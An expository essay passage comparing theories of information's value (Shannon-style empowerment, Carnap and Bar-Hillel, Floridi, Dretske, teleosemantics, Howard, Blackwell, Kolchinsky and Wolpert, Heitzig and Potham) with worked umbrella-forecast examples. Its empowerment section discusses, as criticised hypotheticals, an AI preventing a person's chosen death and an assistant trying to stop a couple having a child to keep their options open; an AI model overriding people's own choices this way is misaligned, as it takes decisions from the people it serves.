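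The commenter JenniferRM asked how the AI would react if, after 500 years of a full life, she decided to die. Cannell answered that an AI concerned only with her empowerment would not want her to give up, and later argued that a well-aligned AI should prevent suicide in any case. Someone else pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

The most technical objection needs no assumptions about what people value. An AI could force a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different universe, but the person would have no idea which one. Encryption doesn't lose any bits, so channel capacity is just as high as if the person knew what each action would do. Instrumental convergence doesn't answer this objection, because nobody can use this kind of power to pursue a goal.

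### Effective empowerment and reward

Channel capacity can also count things people will never do. Cannell notes that some fairly short string of characters would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if you typed it now. Because you could type it, a naive calculation counts the money as yours.

Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, measure influence under the person's actual behaviour instead. They call this effective empowerment:

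ℰ(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · I(aₜ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the assistant's policy and aₜ is the person's action at time t. The state s⁺ lies a random number of steps in the future, about ten on average if γ is 0.9. Because of the sum, the assistant's objective includes the person's influence later on as well as now.

Ana's keypad has a capacity of 20 bits. If she only enters one of two codes, equally often, she uses one bit of it. If she always enters the same code, her effective empowerment at the keypad is zero, even though she could enter another. Myers and colleagues chose effective empowerment partly because an assistant can observe what people do, but not everything they could do. The assistant's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of a future state's probability given the person's latest action to its probability without knowledge of that action.

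They also proved a theorem that connects this measure to what people want. If J is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √ℰ

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718, and β describes how reliably the person chooses actions that serve their goal. At β = 0 they choose at random, and the higher β is, the more they favour the best action. The theorem uses natural logarithms, so ℰ is in nats, each equal to 1.44 bits. For a person with β = 2.718, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5.

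The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, rewards are spread evenly over all states, so before we learn anything about the person, they are as likely to care about one state as any other. Second, every state is reachable, meaning the person and the assistant can behave in some way that gives it a chance of occurring. The horizon must also be long enough, with γ close to 1.

In the proof, the direct effect of a single action fades after a very long time. The action is then connected to the distant future only through the person's goal, which influences both what they do today and where they end up, so the measured influence can't exceed the information that the person's actions carry about their goal. Those actions carry information only if some of them serve the goal better than others, because a person who would gain equally from every action chooses at random. A person with high effective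 empowerment must therefore be able to obtain some reward.

Myers and colleagues believe this is the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. It is a lower bound, so an assistant that increases a person's influence raises the guaranteed minimum reward, but the person's actual reward could still fall if it was already above that minimum. The guarantee is also an average over everything a person might want, so someone with one particular goal might gain influence while that goal stays out of reach. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The couple will have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday, so an assistant that protects their options might try to stop them from having the child.

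## Semantic theories: information must be about something

The formulas for curiosity and empowerment don't depend on what the agent's observations are about. Philosophers who study information usually start with things that are about the world and can be wrong about it, such as sentences, beliefs and alarm calls. They disagree about what makes a signal about one thing rather than another, and about whether a false message contains any information.

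### Content as excluded possibilities

Four years after Shannon's paper, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952) gave the first detailed theory of the information conveyed by a sentence's meaning. It defined a sentence's content as the possibilities the sentence rules out.

D'Alfonso (2011), in *On Quantifying Semantic Information*, illustrates the theory with a language that can describe only whether the weather will be hot, rainy and windy. Three yes-or-no facts allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, which we can treat as equally likely. "Hot and rainy" rules out six of them and leaves two, one with wind and one without. If p(s) is the share of states in which sentence s is true, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's two measures are

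cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

| Sentence | States it leaves open | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy | 1 | 0.875 | 3 bits |
| Hot and rainy | 2 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| Hot or windy | 6 | 0.25 | 0.415 bits |
| Hot or not hot | 8 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Hot and not hot | 0 | 1 | infinite |

Carnap and Bar-Hillel needed two measures because our intuitions about amounts of information conflict. If Ana learns that it will be hot and then that it will be rainy, inf gives her one bit each time, which seems right for two unrelated facts. The measure cont gives her 0.5 for the first fact and only 0.25 for the second, because "hot" has already excluded half of the states that "rainy" excludes. But under inf, two sentences together can contain more information than the sum of their separate amounts. Carnap and Bar-Hillel imagined an object that could be any of 64 kinds. Two sentences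 each narrow it down to 32 kinds, and the two lists share only one kind. Each sentence carries one bit by itself, and the pair carries six.

The formula for inf is the same as for Shannon's surprise, but the probability is different. Shannon uses how often a source sends a message, while Carnap and Bar-Hillel use a logical probability, which depends on the language. In a rainforest, a forecast of rain is hardly surprising, but "rainy" still contains one bit because its logical probability doesn't depend on the climate.

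Their theory also leaves out the actual listener. They compared semantic information to what an ideal receiver would learn, one who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics. Such a receiver learns nothing from "17 × 19 = 323", so the sentence contains no semantic information, though they accepted that it could inform an actual person in some other sense. Schmidhuber's compression progress is closer to everyday usefulness here, because it rewards an agent for finding a pattern in observations it already has.

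The theory also does not separate important facts from trivia. A full description of the hallway digits contains 20 bits, while a full description of the weather contains only three. To avoid this, an engineer would have to build a language with no words for the digits.

### A paradox about contradictions

"Hot and not hot" rules out all eight states, so it contains more information than any sentence that could be true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and described a contradiction as "too informative to be true". Information in their sense need not be true.

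Floridi (2004), in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, called this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox. He thought it odd that "a triangle has four sides" should contain more information than "the earth has only one moon". In his own theory, only true content counts as information, and a statement's informativeness depends on its distance θ from the actual situation. A complete and accurate description has a distance of 0. For a true but vague statement, θ is the share of possible states in which it would be true. For a false one, θ is negative, and its size is the share of the statement's component claims that are false. Informativeness is then

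ι = 1 − θ²

Suppose the day is hot, rainy and windy. "Hot and rainy" is true in two of the eight states, so θ is 0.25 and ι is 0.94. "Hot or windy" scores only 0.44. "Hot or not hot" is true in every state, so it scores zero. Floridi sets θ at −1 for contradictions, so they also score zero.

The false statement "hot, rainy and calm" has one error in three claims and scores 0.89, more than the true but vague "hot or windy". Floridi regards this as a strength, since a nearly true statement can be worth more than a true but uninformative one. It is harder to defend his formula's result for the forecast "cold, dry and calm", which has a distance of −1 even though his own conditions reserve that value for contradictions. D'Alfonso points out that the theory measures true and false statements in different ways, so it can give the same score to a true statement and a false one that seems clearly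 less informative. D'Alfonso would instead use existing measures of truthlikeness, which compare any statement with the whole truth. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's approach does not remove the paradox.

Calculating any of these distance measures requires knowing the actual situation. An agent exploring an unfamiliar building doesn't have that knowledge, so it can't calculate how informative its own beliefs are.

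### Dretske's demand for certainty

Fred Dretske wanted a theory of what information a particular signal carries, not just how much. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske (1983) notes that Shannon's quantities are averages over many signals. We can average the number of bits in the news that his grandmother has had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married, but the two have no average content.

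In Dretske's definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes that certain. The perfect forecast meets this condition. The fallible forecast raises the probability of rain only to 0.79, so it never carries the information that it will rain, even though it has 0.46 bits of mutual information with the weather. The dependence must also be lawful. Dretske's thermometer carries information about his room, but not about another room that happens to be at the same temperature.

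Dretske defended the requirement of certainty by showing what goes wrong with a lower threshold. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that made rain and wind each 0.91 likely could carry the information that it will rain and the information that it will be windy, but not the information that it will do both. Information could also disappear along a chain of messages, even though every link met the threshold. He thought that a copy of a copy should carry whatever the original did, and called this the xerox principle. Any threshold below one also seems arbitrary. If someone draws a ball from a bag with 94 red balls and six white ones, you don't know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

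Suppes, in *Probability and Information*, replied that information does decay as people pass it on, and that we expect and allow for this. If Ana repeats the fallible forecast to a neighbour who mishears it one time in ten, the neighbour's version will be right on 82% of days, and most people would still call it informative.

Dretske's certainty requirement is also less strict than it looks. The spring in a voltmeter might break, so strictly speaking no reading makes a voltage certain. Dretske treats a working spring as a fixed background condition and gives such failures a probability of zero. He admits that the choice of background conditions is partly pragmatic, so two people who worry about different failures could disagree about what information a reading carries.

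### Does information have to be true?

Dretske's definition rules out false information, because nothing false can have a probability of one. He compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck, and Floridi compares it to a false policeman. By Dretske's test, even the backwards forecast carries true information, because an announcement of sun makes rain certain.

Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, disagree. They argue that if the concept of information is to help explain human cognition, it must include false information. A traveller with an old timetable reads, remembers and acts on it just as a traveller with the current one does, and a psychologist needs a word for what both took in. Fresco and Michael also think the paradox about contradictions is only apparent and depends partly on treating "information" and "informativeness" as the same thing.

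Floridi separates the two as well, so part of this dispute is about terminology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 guests" is false, but it helps the caterer far more than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200". Being close to the truth can therefore matter more for usefulness than being true. How close a statement needs to be depends on its purpose. One guest too many hardly matters to a caterer, but someone arranging the guests in pairs needs to know whether the number is odd. Floridi's formula counts every false claim equally, so it cannot reflect this difference.

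### What a signal is for

Whether or not information can be false, beliefs can, and any theory of what they mean has to allow for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this is hard if a mental state means whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. Since the fox caused her belief, the belief would mean "a cat or a small fox" and would therefore be true. The same reasoning applies to every other mistake, so no belief could be false.

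Dretske tried to solve this by looking at how people learn concepts. A child who learns the word "bird" from examples and corrections develops an internal state that responds to information about birds. If the child later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means bird, because that is the information it developed to carry. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that an aeroplane might have produced the same response during the lessons, so the lessons don't determine what the state means. Dretske later proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and that it can fail to perform this function, just as a damaged heart can fail to pump blood.

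Theories of this kind are called teleosemantics, and Ruth Millikan developed one of the most influential. In *Naturalizing Intentionality*, Millikan (2014) defines a thing's proper functions as the effects that explain why its predecessors were selected or copied. These effects need not be common. Camouflage has the function of hiding small animals from predators, even though predators eat most of them. The effects also need not be good for anyone. Children keep pestering their parents for things because it occasionally works, so getting parents to give in is one of the functions of pestering.

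For Millikan, a signal represents the condition that explains how it helped its users in the past. A honeybee returning to the hive performs a dance whose form varies with the location of nectar. Other bees follow the dance, and in the past this brought food to the hive when the dance matched where the nectar was. A dance that sends them to an empty field is therefore false. The dancer doesn't have to understand the dance, and according to Millikan it apparently doesn't, since it flies back to the nectar by its own roundabout route while the others fly straight there.

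The standard test case is a frog with an inner state that makes it snap at flies, but also at small pellets. According to Bergman, this state might represent a fly, food, or just a small, dark, moving object. On the last reading, a frog that swallows a pellet has made no mistake. Millikan would choose food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nutritious. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, likewise argues that the meaning of a monkey's alarm call depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave. Other teleosemanticists look at what produces the state. Collier, in *Seeing Past Causes*, contrasts Karen Neander's view, which concerns what is supposed to cause a state, with views about what the state is supposed to vary with. These two kinds of view can assign different meanings to the same state. For instance, a barometer's reading is caused by air pressure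 but also varies with the chance of rain.

All of these theories rely on history. If a frog came together by chance, with no ancestors, its states would have no functions and hence no meaning, even if it caught flies as well as any other frog. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's survival-based proposal avoids this because it depends on what keeps the system going now. Training might supply the history for an artificial agent, since Millikan says that behaviour learned by trial and error can have proper functions.

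### Meaning from statistics and payoffs

According to Millikan, Nicholas Shea proposed that teleosemantics should also require simple representations to carry correlational information. In his 2010 book *Signals*, Brian Skyrms made the more radical argument that meaning can arise from the statistics of a simple game, without a shared language or any intention to communicate.

David Lewis introduced the signaling game in 1969. The world is in one of two states. A sender sees the state and chooses one of two signals, and a receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn a reward if the act suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, but players who simply repeat whatever earned them rewards usually settle on a code, and chance determines which signal stands for which state.

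Skyrms describes a signal's content by how it changes the probability of each state:

log₂ [ P(state | signal) / P(state) ]

When Ana's fallible forecast predicts rain, the log ratio of new to old probability is +1.40 bits for rain and −1.77 bits for a dry day. The average of these values, weighted by the new probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, 0.75 bits. When the perfect forecast predicts rain, the value for a dry day is minus infinity because the forecast rules out that state. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content is therefore a special case of this measure, which also assigns content to signals that fall short of Dretske's certainty.

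Falsehood is harder to derive from statistics alone. Suppose an eagle is nearby 1% of the time. The monkeys always call when there is one, but they also call 4% of the time when there isn't. Each call then raises the probability of an eagle from 1% to about 20%, so an eagle is possible but unlikely. We can't tell from these probabilities alone whether the call means "eagle" and is usually false, or means "perhaps an eagle" and is always true.

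In their 2018 article *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao used payoffs to answer this. Their measure, functional content, is how much each state of the world contributes to keeping the sender's and receiver's habits stable. A monkey that hides when there is an eagle saves its life, and one that hides when there isn't loses a few minutes of feeding. Only the eagles make it worth responding to the call, so the call means "eagle", and the four out of five calls made when there is no eagle are false alarms.

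If this is right, a theory of meaning may need little more than Shannon's statistics and a table of payoffs. It can allow for error without requiring certainty or an outside observer to interpret the signals. But functional content depends heavily on the payoffs. If we changed what the monkeys gain or lose by hiding, the same calls with the same frequencies could have a different functional content.

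### Applying these conditions to the rewards

A reward for information gain is close to Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure, with the agent's own beliefs in place of logical probabilities. If the agent's model has a variable for the weather, the gain can be about the weather. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent's new beliefs are true. If the fallible forecast predicts rain and the day stays dry, an agent in Ana's place still earns 0.75 bits, even though its belief moved away from the truth. An agent that knows how reliable its source is will form more accurate beliefs on average, but one that trusts a worthless source can keep earning reward for updates that mislead it.

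Learning progress is stricter because the agent's predictions have to match its later observations, but those observations can be wrong. If its thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, the agent will soon predict every reading perfectly and earn a reward for learning to do so. By Dretske's definition, the readings give it no information about the room's temperature, because they don't depend on that temperature.

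Empowerment can meet Dretske's condition, but the information is about the wrong thing, namely the agent's own actions. On the open floor of the grid, the cell where the agent ends up shows with certainty which action it took. High empowerment therefore means that the agent's surroundings carry a lot of information about the agent, but the agent may have learned nothing new about them.

Skill discovery is almost one of Skyrms's signalling games. The label is the state of nature, the policy is the sender, the states the agent reaches are the signals, and the discriminator is the receiver. The policy and the discriminator both succeed when the discriminator guesses the label. By Skyrms's account, the agent's behaviour acquires content, so a robot's backflip might come to mean "label 5". But label 5 is an arbitrary number, and nothing outside the training depends on it.

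Training on an intrinsic reward keeps the internal states that help an agent earn it, so those states may well have functions in the sense used in Millikan's teleosemantics. A state that steers a curious agent towards unpredictable places could represent unpredictability, much as the frog's state represents food. Its function would be to earn the reward, whether or not it was useful to the person running the agent. A designer could make that person the receiver and reward the agent when its signals help them to act well. The signals would then be about whatever the person's success depends on, but the reward would come from a task and no longer be intrinsic.

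## Purpose-based theories: information is worth what it does for a decision, a goal or survival

The payoffs that give a monkey's alarm call its meaning also make it valuable, since hiding from an eagle saves the monkey's life. Purpose-based theories value information as a means to an end, so the same message can be valuable to one listener and worthless to another. The theories differ in which ends they consider. Decision theorists use the goals of the person making the decision. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the survival of a physical system, and a recent proposal for AI systems includes every goal that a person might have.

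### What a forecast is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory*, published in 1966, helped to establish the measure that decision theorists use. The value of information is the gain in expected utility from receiving a message before deciding. If a is the action, s the state of the world, o the message and u the utility, it is

VOI = E[ maxₐ E[u(a, s) | o] ] − maxₐ E[u(a, s)]

The first term is what the person can expect if they read the message and then choose the best action. The second is what they can expect if they choose without reading it.

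Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers Ana's utility by 2 and getting wet lowers it by 10. The chance of rain is 0.3, so leaving the umbrella at home lowers her utility by 3 on average. Without a forecast, she should therefore always take the umbrella, which gives her a utility of −2. With a perfect forecast, she carries it only on the 30% of days when it rains, so her average utility is −0.6. The forecast is worth the difference, 1.4. Reading the 20 random digits on the hallway screen changes neither her estimate of the chance of rain nor her decision to take the umbrella, so the screen is worth nothing.

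All of the forecast's value comes from its less surprising message. A prediction of rain carries 1.74 bits of surprise but doesn't change what Ana does, because she would have taken the umbrella anyway. A prediction of dry weather saves her 2, though it carries only 0.51 bits of surprise.

Ana should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2, so a forecast has value to her only if it can move her belief across that threshold. Another forecast might be right on 60% of days. When it predicts a dry day, the chance of rain falls from 0.3 to 0.22, and she still takes the umbrella. This forecast has a little mutual information with the weather but no value to her.

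The threshold for taking the umbrella depends on what is at stake. If Ana carries a camera that rain would ruin, getting wet might cost her 100, and she should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.02. With the forecast that is right nine days in ten, the chance stays above 0.02 even when the forecast is dry. She therefore takes the umbrella either way, and the forecast's 0.46 bits are worthless to her, while a perfect forecast is still worth 1.4. If she has no umbrella and has to go out, neither forecast is worth anything.

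| What Ana consults (getting wet costs 10) | Mutual information with the weather | Change in her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecast | 0.88 bits | +1.40 |
| Forecast right 9 days in 10 | 0.46 bits | +1.02 |
| Forecast right 6 days in 10 | 0.02 bits | 0 |
| Inverted forecast, if she knows it is inverted | 0.88 bits | +1.40 |
| Inverted forecast, if she trusts it | 0.88 bits | −2.40 |
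| Hallway screen | 0 bits | 0 |

If Ana trusts the inverted forecast, which is always wrong, she leaves the umbrella at home on every wet day and carries it on every dry one. Her average is then −4.4, which is 2.4 worse than with no forecast. If she knows the forecast is always wrong, she gains the full 1.4. Howard's measure assumes that she knows how reliable the source is, so the value of information can't be negative, because she could always ignore the message and do what she would have done without it.

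Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) describe how information can also have negative value under ambiguity, when people can't assign a definite probability to each state. Whether it does depends on their attitude to ambiguity.

Analysts can measure the value of information as a gain in utility or as the highest price the person should pay for it. If Ana's costs are in euros and she is indifferent to risk, both are 1.4. But a utility scale has no natural unit, so multiplying all her utilities by ten would raise the gain to 14 without changing the price she should pay. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against relying on the utility gain for comparisons across decision problems when attitudes to risk matter.

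### When one source is better for everyone

An engineer who doesn't know what tasks an agent will face can't specify the utility function u. However, an exact condition determines when one source of information is at least as good as another for every possible task.

The statistician David Blackwell studied how to compare experiments, where an experiment is any observation whose result depends on the unknown state of the world. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, used a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can achieve with the first any pattern of losses they could achieve with the second.

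To compare two sources without checking every decision problem, we can ask whether one is a garbling of the other. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone could imitate B by adding noise to A's messages, without looking at the world again. The forecast that is right nine days in ten is a garbling of the perfect forecast, because reversing a random tenth of the perfect forecast's messages produces the same pattern of errors. Anyone with A can therefore do at least as well as someone with B in any decision problem, by adding the noise and following the same decision rule.

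The converse is harder to prove. In 1951 Blackwell showed that with two possible states, such as rain and dry weather, if one source is at least as good as another for every decision, then garbling the first can reproduce the second. Others soon extended the result to more states for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the limit on outcomes. If A ranks above B by garbling, then A combined with a further independent source also ranks above B combined with that same source.

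Garbling can't increase mutual information, so a reward in bits never ranks the worse of two comparable sources above the better one. But most pairs of sources aren't comparable. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two channels, each of which transmits one state perfectly and the other with an error rate of one in ten. If these were weather forecasts, one would never miss rain but would give a false alarm on a tenth of dry days, while the other would never give a false alarm but would miss a tenth of wet days. Suppose Ana has a neighbour whose hands are usually full, so carrying an umbrella lowers his payoff by 8.

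| | Never misses rain | Never gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the weather | 0.62 bits | 0.70 bits |
| Value to Ana | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| Value to her neighbour | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Ana should choose the forecast with fewer bits, because getting soaked is much worse for her than carrying an umbrella she doesn't need. Her neighbour should choose the other forecast. An agent that chose the forecast with more bits for both of them would choose wrongly for Ana.

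A larger number of bits can even be worth nothing. In another example by Rauh and colleagues, retold here as a game, a prize is behind the left door with probability 3/8, behind the right door with probability 1/4, and otherwise behind neither. The player may open one door. Without help, the player should choose the left door, which wins 3/8 of the time.

A detailed hint has two possible messages. One means there is a 3/4 chance of no prize and a 1/4 chance that the prize is on the left. The other means that left and right are equally likely. This hint carries 0.66 bits about the prize, but the player still wins only 3/8 of the time. A vaguer hint carries 0.31 bits and raises the chance of winning to 1/2. The detailed hint helps the player tell whether there is a prize, but the player can't do anything about that.

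If the source of the detailed hint couldn't distinguish an empty room from one with the prize on the left, it would give the vaguer hint instead. Blurring the source's view of the world loses information, yet the resulting message helps the player more. This doesn't contradict Blackwell, because garbling adds noise to the message after the source has produced it, while this blurring happens before.

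QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* states that one source is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker if and only if it reduces uncertainty at least as much by every concave measure of uncertainty. Entropy, which is measured in bits, is only one of infinitely many such measures. An agent that has gained more bits may therefore lose its advantage under a measure that reflects the task it is eventually given.

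### Information that keeps a system in existence

Measuring information by its value for a decision requires utilities, and a bacterium doesn't have a table of costs and benefits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, including a rock or "a sample from an alien planet". They define semantic information as the statistical information a system has about its environment that helps cause the system to continue existing.

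They first divide the world into a system and its environment and choose a period of time. They then choose a viability function, which measures the degree to which the system still exists at the end of the period. For this they mainly use negative entropy. A living thing can be in only a tiny fraction of the states that its matter could take. By one estimate, the atoms of the bacterium *E. coli* have on the order of 2 to the power of 46 million possible arrangements for every living one. If a system's entropy is high, its possible states are spread over so many arrangements that it is almost certainly dead.

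Low entropy doesn't guarantee life, though. A bacterium frozen in ice might have less entropy than a live one. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also consider using the probability that the system is in a viable state instead, but that requires knowing which states are viable, and nobody can list them for *E. coli*.

Next comes a thought experiment. We keep the system and the environment as they are but scramble the correlations between them, so that what the system has stored no longer matches its surroundings. In symbols, we replace the joint distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y). Both then follow their usual dynamics, and we compare the system's viability V at the end:

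ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call ΔV the value of information. "Viability value" is a better name here, because it keeps the measure apart from Howard's.

They illustrate it with three examples. If we swap rocks between fields, a year later they will be in much the same condition as if they had stayed, so their information has almost no viability value. A hurricane takes in energy from its surroundings, as an animal does, but if we move it to another stretch of warm sea under cool air, it will be about as strong an hour later, so its information has almost no viability value either. A bird's information about where it has hidden food for the winter does have viability value. If we move the bird to a random forest, its memories no longer lead to food, and it is more likely to die within the year.

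Viability value doesn't identify which of a bird's memories matter for its survival. Suppose the bird knows which of two places holds food, and also has 1,000 bits of information about its environment that make no difference to its survival. Its mutual information with the environment is 1,001 bits, and scrambling all of it wouldn't show which bit affects survival.

To find that bit, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the correlations only partly, by merging states of the environment so that the system can't tell them apart. Each way of merging preserves some number of bits R and leads to some viability. The information/viability curve shows the highest possible viability for each R. For this animal, the curve is flat from 1,001 bits down to one and then drops, because with no bits the animal finds the food only half the time.

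The amount of semantic information is the smallest number of bits that would keep the system as viable as it actually is. Here it is one bit. Semantic efficiency is the semantic information divided by the total mutual information, or 1/1,001 here. By this measure, an animal that memorised the hallway screen would become less efficient without losing any semantic information.

The method also assigns content to the system's states. Once the irrelevant correlations are gone, the content of a state is the probability it assigns to each state of the environment. For the bird, a pattern of brain activity would stand for the likely locations of its food. The content isn't always unique. If the bird knows about two equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one, knowing about either would be enough, so the theory allows either as the content.

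These definitions concern the information a system has at the start. A bacterium that swims towards food starts with little information and measures its surroundings as it goes. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the transfer entropy, which is the information that the environment's current state gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's own current state gives. They call the part that the system needs to survive observed semantic information.

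A single bit can bring in far more energy than the minimum needed to acquire it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger with a million joules of usable energy in one of two places, and a system that has time to visit only one of them. Acquiring a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, and knowing where the hamburger is brings in half a million joules more, on average, than guessing. A bit about something inedible would take the same minimum energy to acquire and bring in none.

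Viability value can also be negative. A mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it would live longer if its information were scrambled. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret this as the system misrepresenting the world. The amount of semantic information is still positive, because it includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. In their simulation of a simple forager, the same 1.37 bits raised viability when the agent moved towards food and lowered it when the agent moved away.

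Howard's measure can't describe such a bacterium, because it assumes that the decision-maker always makes the best use of a message. Scrambling leaves the system's habits unchanged. We can apply it to Ana by using her utility in place of viability. A scrambled forecast still predicts rain on 30% of days, but its predictions are unrelated to when it rains. If she keeps trusting it, her average utility is −2.7, so the working forecast is worth 2.1 by this measure. Howard's measure gives 1.4, because it assumes that without a working forecast she would go back to carrying the umbrella every day. Scrambling gives the inverted forecast a value of −2.1. It therefore measures how much a system depends on its information, which can be a lot even when the information would be easy to replace.

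Survival is also a narrow purpose. Getting wet on the way to work almost never kills anyone, so the forecast worth 1.4 to Ana has almost no viability value. A firefighter who learns that a child is still inside a burning building may be more likely to die as a result. Under this theory, her information would have negative value, like the bacterium's mistake, though she would probably say she had never heard anything more important.

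Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue only that survival is a minimal part of nearly every purpose, since an agent that acts over time must usually continue to exist to achieve anything. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, the time period, and the boundary between system and environment. They suggest making some of these choices less subjective by looking for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information, which might also be a way to detect agents.

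### Goals that a person could reach

An AI system could instead be given the purpose of helping people reach their goals, but those goals may be unknown. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid this problem by considering every goal a person might have. Their approach draws on the economist Amartya Sen's idea of judging people's welfare by what they are capable of doing. It measures power rather than information, but it implies that a message is useful to a person if it helps them reach more of these possible goals, or reach them more reliably.

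A goal g, in their framework, is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what they wanted. The goal-attainment capability C is 1 if the world is already in such a state. It is 0 if the world has reached a final state outside the set. In every other state it is

C(s) = γ · E[ C(s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. This makes C the probability of reaching the goal, with a reduction for delay. If γ is 0.9, a goal that the person has an even chance of reaching in two steps has a capability of 0.405.

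The expectation depends on how the person would act if they had this goal, including their mistakes and false beliefs, and on what other people and the AI system do. Suppose Ana wants to carry an umbrella on wet days and only on wet days. If we ignore the discount, her capability is 0.7 without a forecast, because she can leave the umbrella at home and be right whenever it is dry. The hallway screen leaves it at 0.7. The forecast that is right nine days in ten raises it to 0.9, and a perfect one to 1. If she trusts the inverted forecast, her capability is 0, though someone who knew it was inverted would have a capability of 1.

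A person's individual power combines the capabilities for all their possible goals:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of conditions. Power should depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on their content. Changes in one goal shouldn't affect how the others compare, and unreachable goals should add nothing. These conditions lead to a sum over goals. If delaying every goal equally must not change which of two situations gives more power, each term has to be C raised to some exponent. The logarithm makes power add across separate areas of life, so one bit of choice at home and two at work make three bits.

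The exponent ζ has to be greater than 1 because of a condition that favours reliability. Consider someone who could reach one goal with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. Under this condition, their power must increase if the probabilities change to 0.9 and 0.1. If they are equally likely to have either goal, their chance of success is 0.5 in both cases. The higher score therefore reflects a preference for dependable options, which a person who hasn't yet decided what they want might not share.

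Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of ζ = 2. A person who can reach either of two goals with certainty then has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If a coin toss decides whether they succeed, whichever goal they choose, they have log₂(0.25 + 0.25) = −1 bit. More generally, a person's power is log₂ k when they fully control which of k outcomes occurs, and 0 when one outcome will occur whatever they do. When chance picks among the k outcomes and the person has no influence, their power is (1 − ζ) · log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham think that chance has all the power in this last case, so by symmetry with full control the score should be −log₂ k, which requires ζ = 2.

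Because power can be negative, someone with a chance of getting what they want can, oddly, have less power than someone with no chance. Suppose the two possible goals are to be at a concert tonight and to be somewhere else. Someone who will certainly miss the concert has 0 bits of power, because one of the two goals is sure to come about. Someone who will get in if a coin lands heads has −1 bit. Most people who wanted to hear the concert would rather have the coin toss, but the formula can't reflect that preference because it doesn't include which goal is theirs.

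Counting goals does help with the encrypted box, a thought experiment that commenters raised against Cannell's proposal. In it, each of a person's actions decides the fate of the universe, but they can't tell which action does what. The channel from their actions to k universes has a capacity of log₂ k bits. But they have only a 1/k chance of bringing about any particular universe, so with an exponent of 2 their power is −log₂ k. Getting the correct score requires a model of the person that includes their ignorance of the code.

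Heitzig and Potham describe the information their measure needs as "rather structural than semantic". By "semantic" they mean requiring an understanding of meaning, such as what someone values or which freedoms are fundamental. Their AI system needs information about which states are possible, what actions people can take, where those actions lead and how someone with a given goal would behave. It doesn't need information about why anyone would want to go to a concert, or whether a particular person does.

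The choice of which possible goals to list can bring meaning back into the measure. If a canteen can make 1,000 different sandwiches and the list has a separate goal for each, being able to order any of them would give a person about 10 bits of power, while being able to decide whether to stay in their home would give them one bit. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory had the same problem, because its results depended on the choice of language. Heitzig and Potham recognise that a list may divide some goals much more finely than others, and that someone could manipulate it. They suggest drawing the list from the representations of human goals inside large language models, which would make the measure depend on what people have written about their goals.

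### Who supplies the purpose

In Howard's theory, the purpose comes from the person who decides. Ana's utilities determine what the forecast is worth, and her neighbour's utilities would give it a different value. This theory fits the everyday meaning of "useful" best, but somebody has to find out what Ana's utilities are, and they cover only the decision in front of her. If she expects to face other decisions that she can't yet describe, she can safely say only that she would rather have a source than a garbled version of it.

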